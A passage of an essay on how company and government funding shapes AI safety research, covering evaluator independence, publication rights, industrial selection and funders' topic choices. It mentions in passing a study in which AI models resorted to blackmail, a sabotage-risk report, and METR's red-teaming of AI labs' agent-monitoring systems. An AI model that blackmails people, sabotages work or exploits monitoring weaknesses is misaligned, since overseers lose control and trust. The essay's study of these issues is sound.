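Apollo's rule on employee conversations is also weaker than it looks, because it restricts what Apollo can report. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, Apollo could report this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo found independent proof, according to terms quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal but not the claim. Assessors must also involve OpenAI before having a substantial conversation with an employee the company has not already approved, according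 to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Employees may be cautious anyway, since OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers over their handling of sensitive information.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation would not let the company choose staff and interviewees or set different terms for each assessor. The magazine has its own conflict of interest because its parent company is suing OpenAI, but the published terms largely support the criticism. OpenAI responds that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Assessors can also ask to speak to more employees.

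Goodfire's role is closer to consulting. OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its findings, and thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down. Apollo and SecureBio have a smaller financial link to the companies they assess, since both have won grants from the AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic and OpenAI helped set up. These ties make clear terms more important, though they don't make the evaluators' work useless.

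### Unflattering results that companies did not stop

Several published studies suggest that AI companies do not routinely suppress bad news. For example, Anthropic paid for and promoted a blackmail study by its fellows, although Anthropic's models were among those that misbehaved.

That study is weaker evidence of Anthropic's tolerance for unfavorable findings than it seems, because it made the company look no worse than its competitors and supported its public argument that advanced AI is dangerous. A finding that embarrassed only Anthropic would be a harder test.

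In May, METR (2026) wrote that on the evidence in Anthropic's risk report alone, it would probably have disagreed with the company's conclusion that the catastrophic risk from automated AI research was very low. It accepted the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests. METR's staff have also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents, and did the same at OpenAI with a Redwood researcher. They found new weaknesses in both companies' systems and published them. METR took no money for this work, so it mainly shows that evaluators who depend on a company for access can still publish criticism of it.

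Readers can't tell from published papers how many projects went unpublished. Anthropic says that over 65 percent of its fellows have published work from the fellowship, which leaves up to 35 percent who have not. Most of the missing projects may have failed or be unfinished. Anthropic could show whether this is so by keeping a public register that lists each project at the start and later gives the reason if no paper followed. Medical researchers already register many trials at the start so that others can notice when results are missing.

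### Disclosure, publication rights, outside selection and refusal

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard. One paragraph stating honestly who paid, what they received in return and whether they saw the paper first would have prevented most of the FrontierMath dispute. But disclosure only gives readers a reason for suspicion, without showing them how much to discount a result. It also evidently did not remove the difference in results that Lundh and colleagues found, since they must have known who sponsored the studies they compared.

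A guaranteed right to publish is a stronger protection because it covers the results a sponsor would most like to hide. Its main drawback is that companies may share less if they can't control what is published. Some delay is reasonable, since a paper on how to remove a model's safeguards could help attackers before the company has fixed the problem. Computer security researchers often give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw, then publish whether or not it has acted. AI safety contracts could use the same rule, with a neutral body to settle disputes about what is too dangerous to publish.

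Publication rights do little to stop a conflict of interest from affecting a researcher's tone or how hard they look for problems. METR (2026) partly addressed the problem of redactions when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It read the unredacted version and judged publicly whether the redactions were justified, so someone outside the company had checked the text withheld from readers. METR has been less strict about smaller evaluations. Sato, who works there, listed the passages cut from its GPT-5 evaluation and thought company review was reasonable for a public report that was not meant as formal oversight.

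Arm's-length selection, in which a company pays into a fund and an independent panel chooses the projects, works best for ordinary research grants. The company can then punish a critical group only by withdrawing from the whole fund, which would be conspicuous and damaging to the company. But the Alignment Project took nearly seven months from opening applications to announcing its grants. A panel also cannot offer researchers the close mentoring that Anthropic gives its fellows, or give them access to a lab's unreleased models.

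Refusing company money removes the financial motive most completely, but it is also the most expensive option. It is the right choice for a group whose main job is to judge AI companies. If a group with a $2 million budget gets 20 percent of it from a company, refusing that money would lose it $400,000, or nearly three posts at Timaeus's cost per post. METR can raise that much elsewhere, but a new group often can't. Many would have to ask Coefficient for the difference, which would reduce company influence but leave them more exposed to a sudden loss of funding.

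If every frontier lab paid a fixed fee to an independent body that assigned and paid evaluators, the evaluators could earn fair pay without depending on the company they test. The labs would have no say in who examined them, and evaluators would not lose their next job for writing a harsh report. The fee would have to be compulsory, because a company that paid voluntarily could stop after the first bad review.

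## How funders shape what gets studied

Publication rights and independent selection protect the results of research that is already planned. Funders also influence what researchers study, and they can do this without asking anyone to change a finding.

Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, describe one way funders shape research, which they call industrial selection. A company looks for researchers whose methods already produce results it likes, pays them to do more, and leaves everyone else alone. The researchers' beliefs don't change, but they publish more and train more students, so their methods spread.

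### Heart drugs and a convenient test

Holman and Bruner's main example is a group of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Most heart attacks start with an irregular heartbeat, so many cardiologists around 1980 expected the drugs to prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown's more cautious group at Harvard treated only high-risk patients and judged the drugs by how many patients died, which took years to measure. Joel Morganroth and others measured only whether a drug made the heartbeat regular, which took days or weeks and cost far less.

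Drug companies paid for the quick method. They also arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how regulators should assess the drugs, where one speaker called counting deaths "unreasonably expensive". Another researcher, Winkle, had used the quick method with company money, but then noticed possible deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously. The companies cancelled Winkle's contracts. By the mid-1980s, researchers without company money were using the quick method too.

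In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs made patients more likely to die. By then the drugs had probably killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands. Many company-funded researchers helped lead that trial, so it is hard to accuse them of hiding the danger. Morganroth had also favoured the quick method before he worked with the companies.

### How industrial selection works

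Holman and Bruner also built a simulation in which funding cannot corrupt anyone, because the simulated researchers ignore who pays them. Twenty researchers choose between two treatments. Treatment A works 50 percent of the time, and treatment B, which a company sells, works 45 percent of the time. In each round, every researcher runs 50 to 100 trials of whichever treatment they think is better. They then see some of their colleagues' results and apply Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs in light of evidence.

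Each researcher's method has a fixed bias. One person's way of measuring success might make B appear to work 49 percent of the time, while another's makes it 42 percent. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and a newcomer copies the method of someone already in the field. If researcher k runs Eₖ trials in a round, the chance that the newcomer copies k is:

**Eₖ / (total number of trials run by all the researchers)**

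The company pays for extra trials by any researcher whose method makes B look more than 3 percentage points better than it is. Those researchers then produce more of the data their colleagues see, and newcomers are more likely to copy them.

Even small amounts of company money made the group significantly less likely to settle on the better treatment, and larger amounts made it less likely still. The money did not have this effect when everyone used the same method, because the company could not favor some researchers over others based on their methods.

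An independent funder could make things worse by rewarding the most productive researchers, because much of its money then went to people whose output the company had already increased. The group did much better when the independent funder ignored company-paid trials in judging productivity.

The simulated researchers can never discover that their methods are biased, while real cardiologists eventually ran the trial that exposed the quick method's flaw. The simulation also models which of two answers a field accepts, while AI safety funders mostly influence which questions it asks. But funding and training can spread a topic the same way they spread a method, whether or not there is a right answer to converge on.

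Suppose two approaches to AI safety start with ten researchers each, and funders expand the first by 20 percent in every round of grants while leaving the second unchanged. After five rounds, the first approach has 71 percent of the researchers. After ten, it has 10 × 1.2¹⁰, or about 62, which is 86 percent of the total, even though the second approach still has its original ten.

If an independent funder then pays for 36 more researchers and divides them between the approaches in proportion to existing work, 31 will use the first approach and its share will stay at 86 percent. Even if all 36 use the second approach, the first will still have 57 percent of the researchers.

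In AI safety, the quick heart test might correspond to a benchmark that a company can run overnight before it releases a model. A slower method would follow the model's effects on its users for a year. A lab with a release date has good reason to pay for the benchmark, even if everyone involved is honest. Company fellowships also resemble the copying step in the simulation. Anthropic requires fellows' projects to fit its research priorities, and fellows who go on to work in the field can teach the same methods to others. Industrial selection is therefore plausible in AI safety, but this doesn't prove it has happened.

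### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

A funder could instead try to persuade researchers to change topics, but this is expensive, at least in medicine. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Myers studied how scientists responded when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) set aside money for particular subjects. Each call for applications offered roughly $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic such as brain tumours in children (Myers, *Scientist led or mission oriented*, 2019).

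To estimate how much money it takes to get scientists to change subject, Myers used the amount each funding call offered, its similarity to each scientist's earlier papers, and whether the scientist applied. An algorithm measured similarity by shared topics, giving more weight to rare ones. If scientists ignore a large call slightly outside their subject but apply to a smaller one within it, their choices show roughly how much money would make up for the difference.

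Myers found that scientists needed a fourfold increase in expected funding to move one standard deviation further from their earlier work. In an earlier version of the study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), the figure was an extra $1 million a year. One standard deviation is a small step. Myers's examples of next projects for a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys span only two standard deviations, from a dengue vaccine trial in monkeys to a new way of monitoring genetic changes in viruses.

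Myers also estimates that a scientist would expect roughly $4 million to change their research by 30 percent, more than any common type of NIH grant provides. Similarity to past work also mattered far more than money when scientists decided whether to apply. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top percentile for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

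Myers also compared winners with losers whose proposals were equally good but had a lower chance of funding because of unrelated NIH budget limits. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years.

By this standard, the calls for AI safety research are small. OpenAI and Eric Schmidt offered $10 million in the Superalignment Fast Grants, and 2,700 people or groups applied, so the average application had an expected value of about $3,700. Few established professors would change subject for that, and most applicants probably already had a suitable idea. The winning proposal at Oxford, for example, centered on the doctoral student's existing research agenda. A small call can still greatly affect a field, but probably more by expanding research that already suits the funder than by changing researchers' interests.

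Computer scientists may be cheaper to redirect than biologists. A single piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000, while a researcher can switch rented processors to a different question the next day. Students and people changing careers also have less specialised knowledge to give up, so fellowships for them may influence a field's topics at a lower cost than grants to professors.

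Steering research can also be worthwhile. Myers found that targeted calls attract more productive scientists, which may more than offset the calls' extra cost. NIH staff said they used such calls to fill gaps in the research the agency funded. AI safety funders could do the same, though they might have to pay for the time researchers need to learn a new subject. Myers knew of no grant meant simply to let scientists change their laboratory's focus.

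### The topics funders name

If small calls mostly expand research that already suits them, the topics they name matter a great deal.

| Programme | Main topics named | Room for other proposals |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants, 2023 | weak-to-strong generalisation, interpretability, scalable oversight, honesty, resistance to attack, new tests | open-ended list |
| Anthropic's fellowship, May and July 2026 cohorts | scalable oversight, resistance to attack, AI control, model organisms, interpretability, AI welfare | projects must fit Anthropic's priorities |
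| OpenAI's Safety Fellowship, 2026 | safety evaluation, ethics, robustness, scalable mitigations, privacy, oversight of agents, severe misuse | open-ended list |
| Alignment Project, first round | preventing dangerous actions by AI systems, designing systems that don't attempt them | any project that addresses either goal |
| Schmidt Sciences' trustworthy AI call, 2026 | causes and forecasting of misalignment, valid tests, lasting remedies, oversight of superhuman systems, risks from many agents | any project that advances the aims of the agenda |

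Funders' research topics overlap heavily. OpenAI's 2023 call, Anthropic's fellowship and the Schmidt Sciences agenda all include methods for supervising very capable systems, and OpenAI's fellowship includes the related problem of overseeing agents. Interpretability and robustness are also common topics. Several funders could reasonably have chosen these problems independently because they are important. A researcher with an idea outside these topics would do better to apply to the Alignment Project than to Anthropic.

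Companies can also influence a government's programme without paying for it. AISI invited applicants to go beyond its questions and suggested they look for ideas in lists from Redwood and two AI companies, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. This was helpful advice for newcomers, but it also gave the companies' priorities a wider audience.

None of the five programmes lists research on limiting AI development, such as how an inspector could verify that a lab had paused a training run, or on the conduct of AI companies, such as whether they keep their published safety promises. The closest topic is a question in the Schmidt Sciences agenda about how to design tests when developers and evaluators have different information.

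This is partly because most of these calls are for technical research, and a political scientist would not normally expect to win a machine-learning grant. That explanation fits OpenAI's fellowship less well, since the fellowship includes ethics and welcomes social scientists. An AI company has an obvious reason not to pay outsiders to study whether it should stop, but this doesn't prove that OpenAI deliberately left the topic out.

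The table shows the topics funders asked for, which may differ from those they funded. A funder may receive no good proposals on a topic it named, or pay for work on one it never mentioned. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, for example, had a co-author with a Superalignment grant, although governance was not on OpenAI's list. Comparing what the funders paid for would require the award lists. OpenAI did not report the subjects of its Superalignment grants in its tax return, its current fellows are still at work, and Schmidt Sciences had not announced its winners by November.

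### What company researchers publish

AI companies' publications provide some evidence of what they study themselves. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. More than 60 percent were about either better ways to use human feedback in training (31 papers) or understanding models' internal workings (19 papers).

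Only two papers were about safety by design, such as mathematical proofs that a system will behave in a certain way. One was about model organisms, and none was specifically about the safety of many interacting AI systems. Delaney and colleagues predicted that these three areas would progress slowly without outside funding, because research on them would do little to improve companies' reputations, help them comply with regulation or make their products more useful. By contrast, methods that use human feedback can make a chatbot both safer and more helpful.

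The prediction has been only partly right. Anthropic now offers fellows projects on model organisms, so at least one company has become more interested in them than Delaney and colleagues expected. Outside funders have turned to the other two areas. Schmidt Sciences included the risks of interacting agents in its call, and the British agency ARIA has paid for research on mathematical guarantees. These examples suggest that funders can find neglected subjects by asking which research would not help a company sell anything.

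*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares five companies with six American universities, a comparison Delaney and colleagues did not make. Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and classified 1,178 as safety and reliability research, 795 from universities and 383 from companies. When several institutions worked on a paper, they divided the credit according to the number of authors from each.

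After that adjustment, 16 percent of the companies' generative AI papers and 12 percent of the universities' were about safety or reliability. The companies' most influential safety research was on alignment and testing, mostly before release, while university researchers did far more work on ethics and bias.

Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for risks that arise when people use AI products. The last column below is calculated from their counts.

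| Subject | University papers | Company papers | University papers for each company paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 6.6 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 5.9 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 4.0 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 3.2 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 2.1 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Factual and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 1.2 |
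| All generative AI papers | 3,578 | 1,527 | 2.3 |

The companies devoted a far smaller share of their papers than the universities did to misinformation and medicine, but a larger share to factual and coding errors. This fits Delaney and colleagues' argument about incentives, since a model that makes fewer errors is also a better product. The counts are small, though, and the search would miss papers that described the same risks in other words.

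Companies and universities both gave little attention to the risks of AI in use. Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies "severely neglect" these risks because only 4 percent of their generative AI papers covered the areas in the table, but the figure for universities was only 6 percent. Matching that rate would have required about 26 more company papers over five years. Neither group had a paper in the sample on addiction to AI systems or on relationships with them. University researchers may have avoided some of this work because only the companies have detailed records of how people use their products.

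Companies may also study these risks without publishing the results. Strauss and colleagues suggest that Google DeepMind has kept more of its research private for competitive reasons. Fewer published papers on misinformation could therefore reflect less research, more secrecy or both. Either way, people outside the company have fewer results to use.

Strauss and colleagues argue that commercial interests and concern about existential risk (the risk that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future) both directed attention towards the model itself and away from its everyday use. If they are right, replacing company money with money from a foundation that has the same concern might change the agenda very little. Critics could call this capture, while the foundation could reply that it is funding research on the most serious danger. A study of publications cannot settle this disagreement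 about which risks matter most.

### Company money and changes in the field

Research that companies conduct or fund also gets more attention. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and colleagues (2025) used acknowledgements to identify the funders of about 49,800 papers at ten leading AI conferences from 1998 to 2022. They studied AI research in general, not only safety.

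The share of papers with industry funding rose from under 2 percent in 2015 to more than 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022. For 2018 to 2022, Gnewuch and colleagues classed 12 percent of industry-funded papers as highly cited, compared with 4 percent of papers with other funding and 2 percent of those with no funding. Industry-funded papers increasingly cited other industry-funded papers.

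Companies may fund researchers who are already successful, so the money may not have caused the extra citations. That would also fit the first step of industrial selection, in which a company chooses researchers for what they already do. To show that selection had shifted the field, a study would need to follow similar researchers before and after some of them received grants, then check whether the recipients' methods spread to their students and colleagues.

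The topics of safety research have changed. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that interpretability and related research fell from 55.9 percent of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5 percent in 2025. Agent foundations, the theoretical study of what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions, fell from 17.6 percent to 0.6 percent. Robustness, defences, control of capabilities and the study of threats together rose from 18 percent to 60 percent.

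The reported percentages for 2020 may be based on very few papers. Six papers on agent foundations and 19 on interpretability, out of 34, would produce exactly those figures. Large language models also became products during this period, which gave researchers new systems to attack and defend. That could explain much of the shift even if no funder had asked for it. A smaller share also does not necessarily mean fewer papers.

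*Brainrot* (2026) found more than 2,000 safety papers at leading AI conferences in 2025, up from about 600 in 2022. Conference papers and large technology companies' safety initiatives both focused mainly on information hazards, such as models leaking private data, and on discrimination and hate speech. It is unclear whether researchers followed the companies, the companies followed the researchers, or both responded to the same public concerns.

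These findings seem to conflict with Strauss and colleagues' conclusion that companies have lost interest in bias. The difference may arise because one study looked at company initiatives and the other at company papers, or because the studies sorted their material differently. Both studies support the view that addiction deserves more attention.

### Governments also change research priorities

Governments have political interests that can affect what research they fund. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyber-attacks and chemical weapons, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre's new mission included working with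 companies on voluntary tests, assessing foreign AI systems and opposing foreign regulation that the administration considered burdensome to American companies.

Changes like these could alter which researchers receive money, but a new name does not prove it. AISI opened the Challenge Fund for AI security research the month after its name changed, which fits the new focus. That July it opened the much larger Alignment Project to fund research on misaligned AI systems, which had been a central concern of AI safety researchers for years. A researcher who studies deception in models could therefore apply for more British money after the change. The prospects are less clear for someone studying the effects of AI on public institutions, since AISI's earlier Systemic Safety Grants suited that work better than either new scheme.

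To show that the new mission changed the grants, a study would need to compare the subjects AISI funded before and after February 2025 and find out when AISI planned each scheme. The American case offers even less evidence about grants, because the US institute was mainly a testing and standards body, not a large funder of outside research.

Evidence of political influence is clearer elsewhere in science. Members of the US Congress ask the NIH to study particular diseases, and Myers reports that those diseases often become the subjects of the agency's targeted calls for proposals. NIH staff can soften such requests. After the Zika outbreak, for example, Congress asked for research on the virus, and the NIH included a Zika vaccine in a broader call covering many dangerous pathogens.

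Bloomfield, in *Republic of Science Grants*, argues that the Trump administration uses science funding to influence what researchers say and study and whom universities hire. Bloomfield calls this use of grants unilateral, but adds that federal grantmakers have long used their authority to govern researchers and universities. *The Industrialization of Research (2026)* argues that a later government can quickly change the priorities of Genesis, a US government system for scientific research with AI, but may inherit computers and software built for the old ones. Research outside the old priorities could then be slower and harder to fund.

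This is an argument about what might happen, not a measurement, but AI safety funders face the same problem on a smaller scale. If a programme funds a shared system for attacking chatbots, the next project that attacks chatbots becomes cheap, while a study of how people use chatbots costs as much as before.

### Research outside company plans

Companies sometimes fund research they would not do themselves. When OpenAI gave money to the Alignment Project, it wrote that independent researchers should test assumptions different from its own. It wanted to support work that would still matter if today's main alignment methods stopped working on more capable systems. Its own researchers could concentrate on projects that need unreleased models and a lot of computing power.

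The awards support this account. The Alignment Project has funded research in mathematics, economics and cognitive science, and OpenAI did not choose the projects. A company that fears it has missed something important also has a selfish reason to fund different ideas.

The same evidence does not show that a company would pay for research that goes against its commercial interests. An economist who finds a better way to test AI systems might help OpenAI, but one who finds that society would benefit from pausing AI development for three years probably would not. The Alignment Project invited the first kind of research and was not designed for the second.

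### Ways to keep the agenda open

An open-topic call lets researchers propose questions the funder has not thought of. The Alignment Project and Schmidt Sciences both allowed some of this freedom. It costs very little, but applicants may still propose whatever they think the reviewers want, and the reviewers may prefer familiar methods. Specialists surveyed in *Expert Survey* (2025) thought concrete work on particular problems was more likely than abstract theory to bring progress soon. A panel with similar views might reject most theoretical proposals even if the call welcomed them.

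A separate review panel stops a company from choosing its favourite researchers directly. This works best if the panel also helps write the call for proposals. Otherwise, the funder has already decided which subjects the panel can consider. The panel should also see a wide range of applications. AISI's final panel saw only shortlisted proposals, so it could not select an unusual idea from the roughly 700 rejected earlier.

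Independent reviewers can still reinforce industrial selection if they reward researchers for work that company money made possible. Suppose one applicant has published twelve papers, six of them with company funding, and another has published eight, none with company funding. A panel that counts papers would choose the first applicant, while one that followed Holman and Bruner's advice would ignore the six company-funded papers and choose the second.

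This rule would be hard to apply fairly, because many papers have several funders and a company may have supported the first applicant because the research was excellent. It would also be unpopular with researchers who had done nothing wrong. Under a milder version, reviewers would consider how much money and computing power each applicant had, and would judge a few papers closely instead of counting them all.

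A partial lottery would reduce the influence of reviewers' tastes. Reviewers would reject weak proposals, fund a few outstanding ones and draw lots among the rest. If the Alignment Project's panel had rejected 21 of the 101 shortlisted proposals and funded the best 30 outright, it could have drawn the other 30 winners from the remaining 50. Each of those 50 would have had a 60 percent chance of funding, whether or not its method was fashionable. AISI could also have truthfully told the losers that they were unlucky, and some might have been more willing to apply again.

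But a lottery cannot restore an approach that has almost disappeared. If 86 percent of the acceptable proposals use one method, about 86 percent of the winners will too. To change that, the funder would have to hold separate draws for different methods, and someone would have to decide in advance which methods deserve one.

Another option is the golden ticket, which lets one reviewer fund a proposal that the others would reject. This could help an unusual idea that has one strong supporter, but a reviewer could also use it to fund a friend. IFP, an American think tank, proposes testing this by giving golden tickets to randomly chosen NIH panels and comparing the projects they fund with those of other panels. AI safety funders could run similar trials, but the Alignment Project's 60 grants would probably be too few to detect anything except a large difference.

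None of these methods would produce much research on limiting AI development or on company conduct if the call for proposals excluded it. Funders who consider those subjects important would have to set money aside for them, preferably from a source that would not lose money if the findings were unwelcome. They would also need a reason to fund a subject beyond its neglect. In *Expert Survey*, specialists rated research on the safety of interacting agents highly, so the lack of company papers on it looks like a real gap. The decline of agent foundations research is harder to judge, since researchers may have left because money went elsewhere or they found more promising work.
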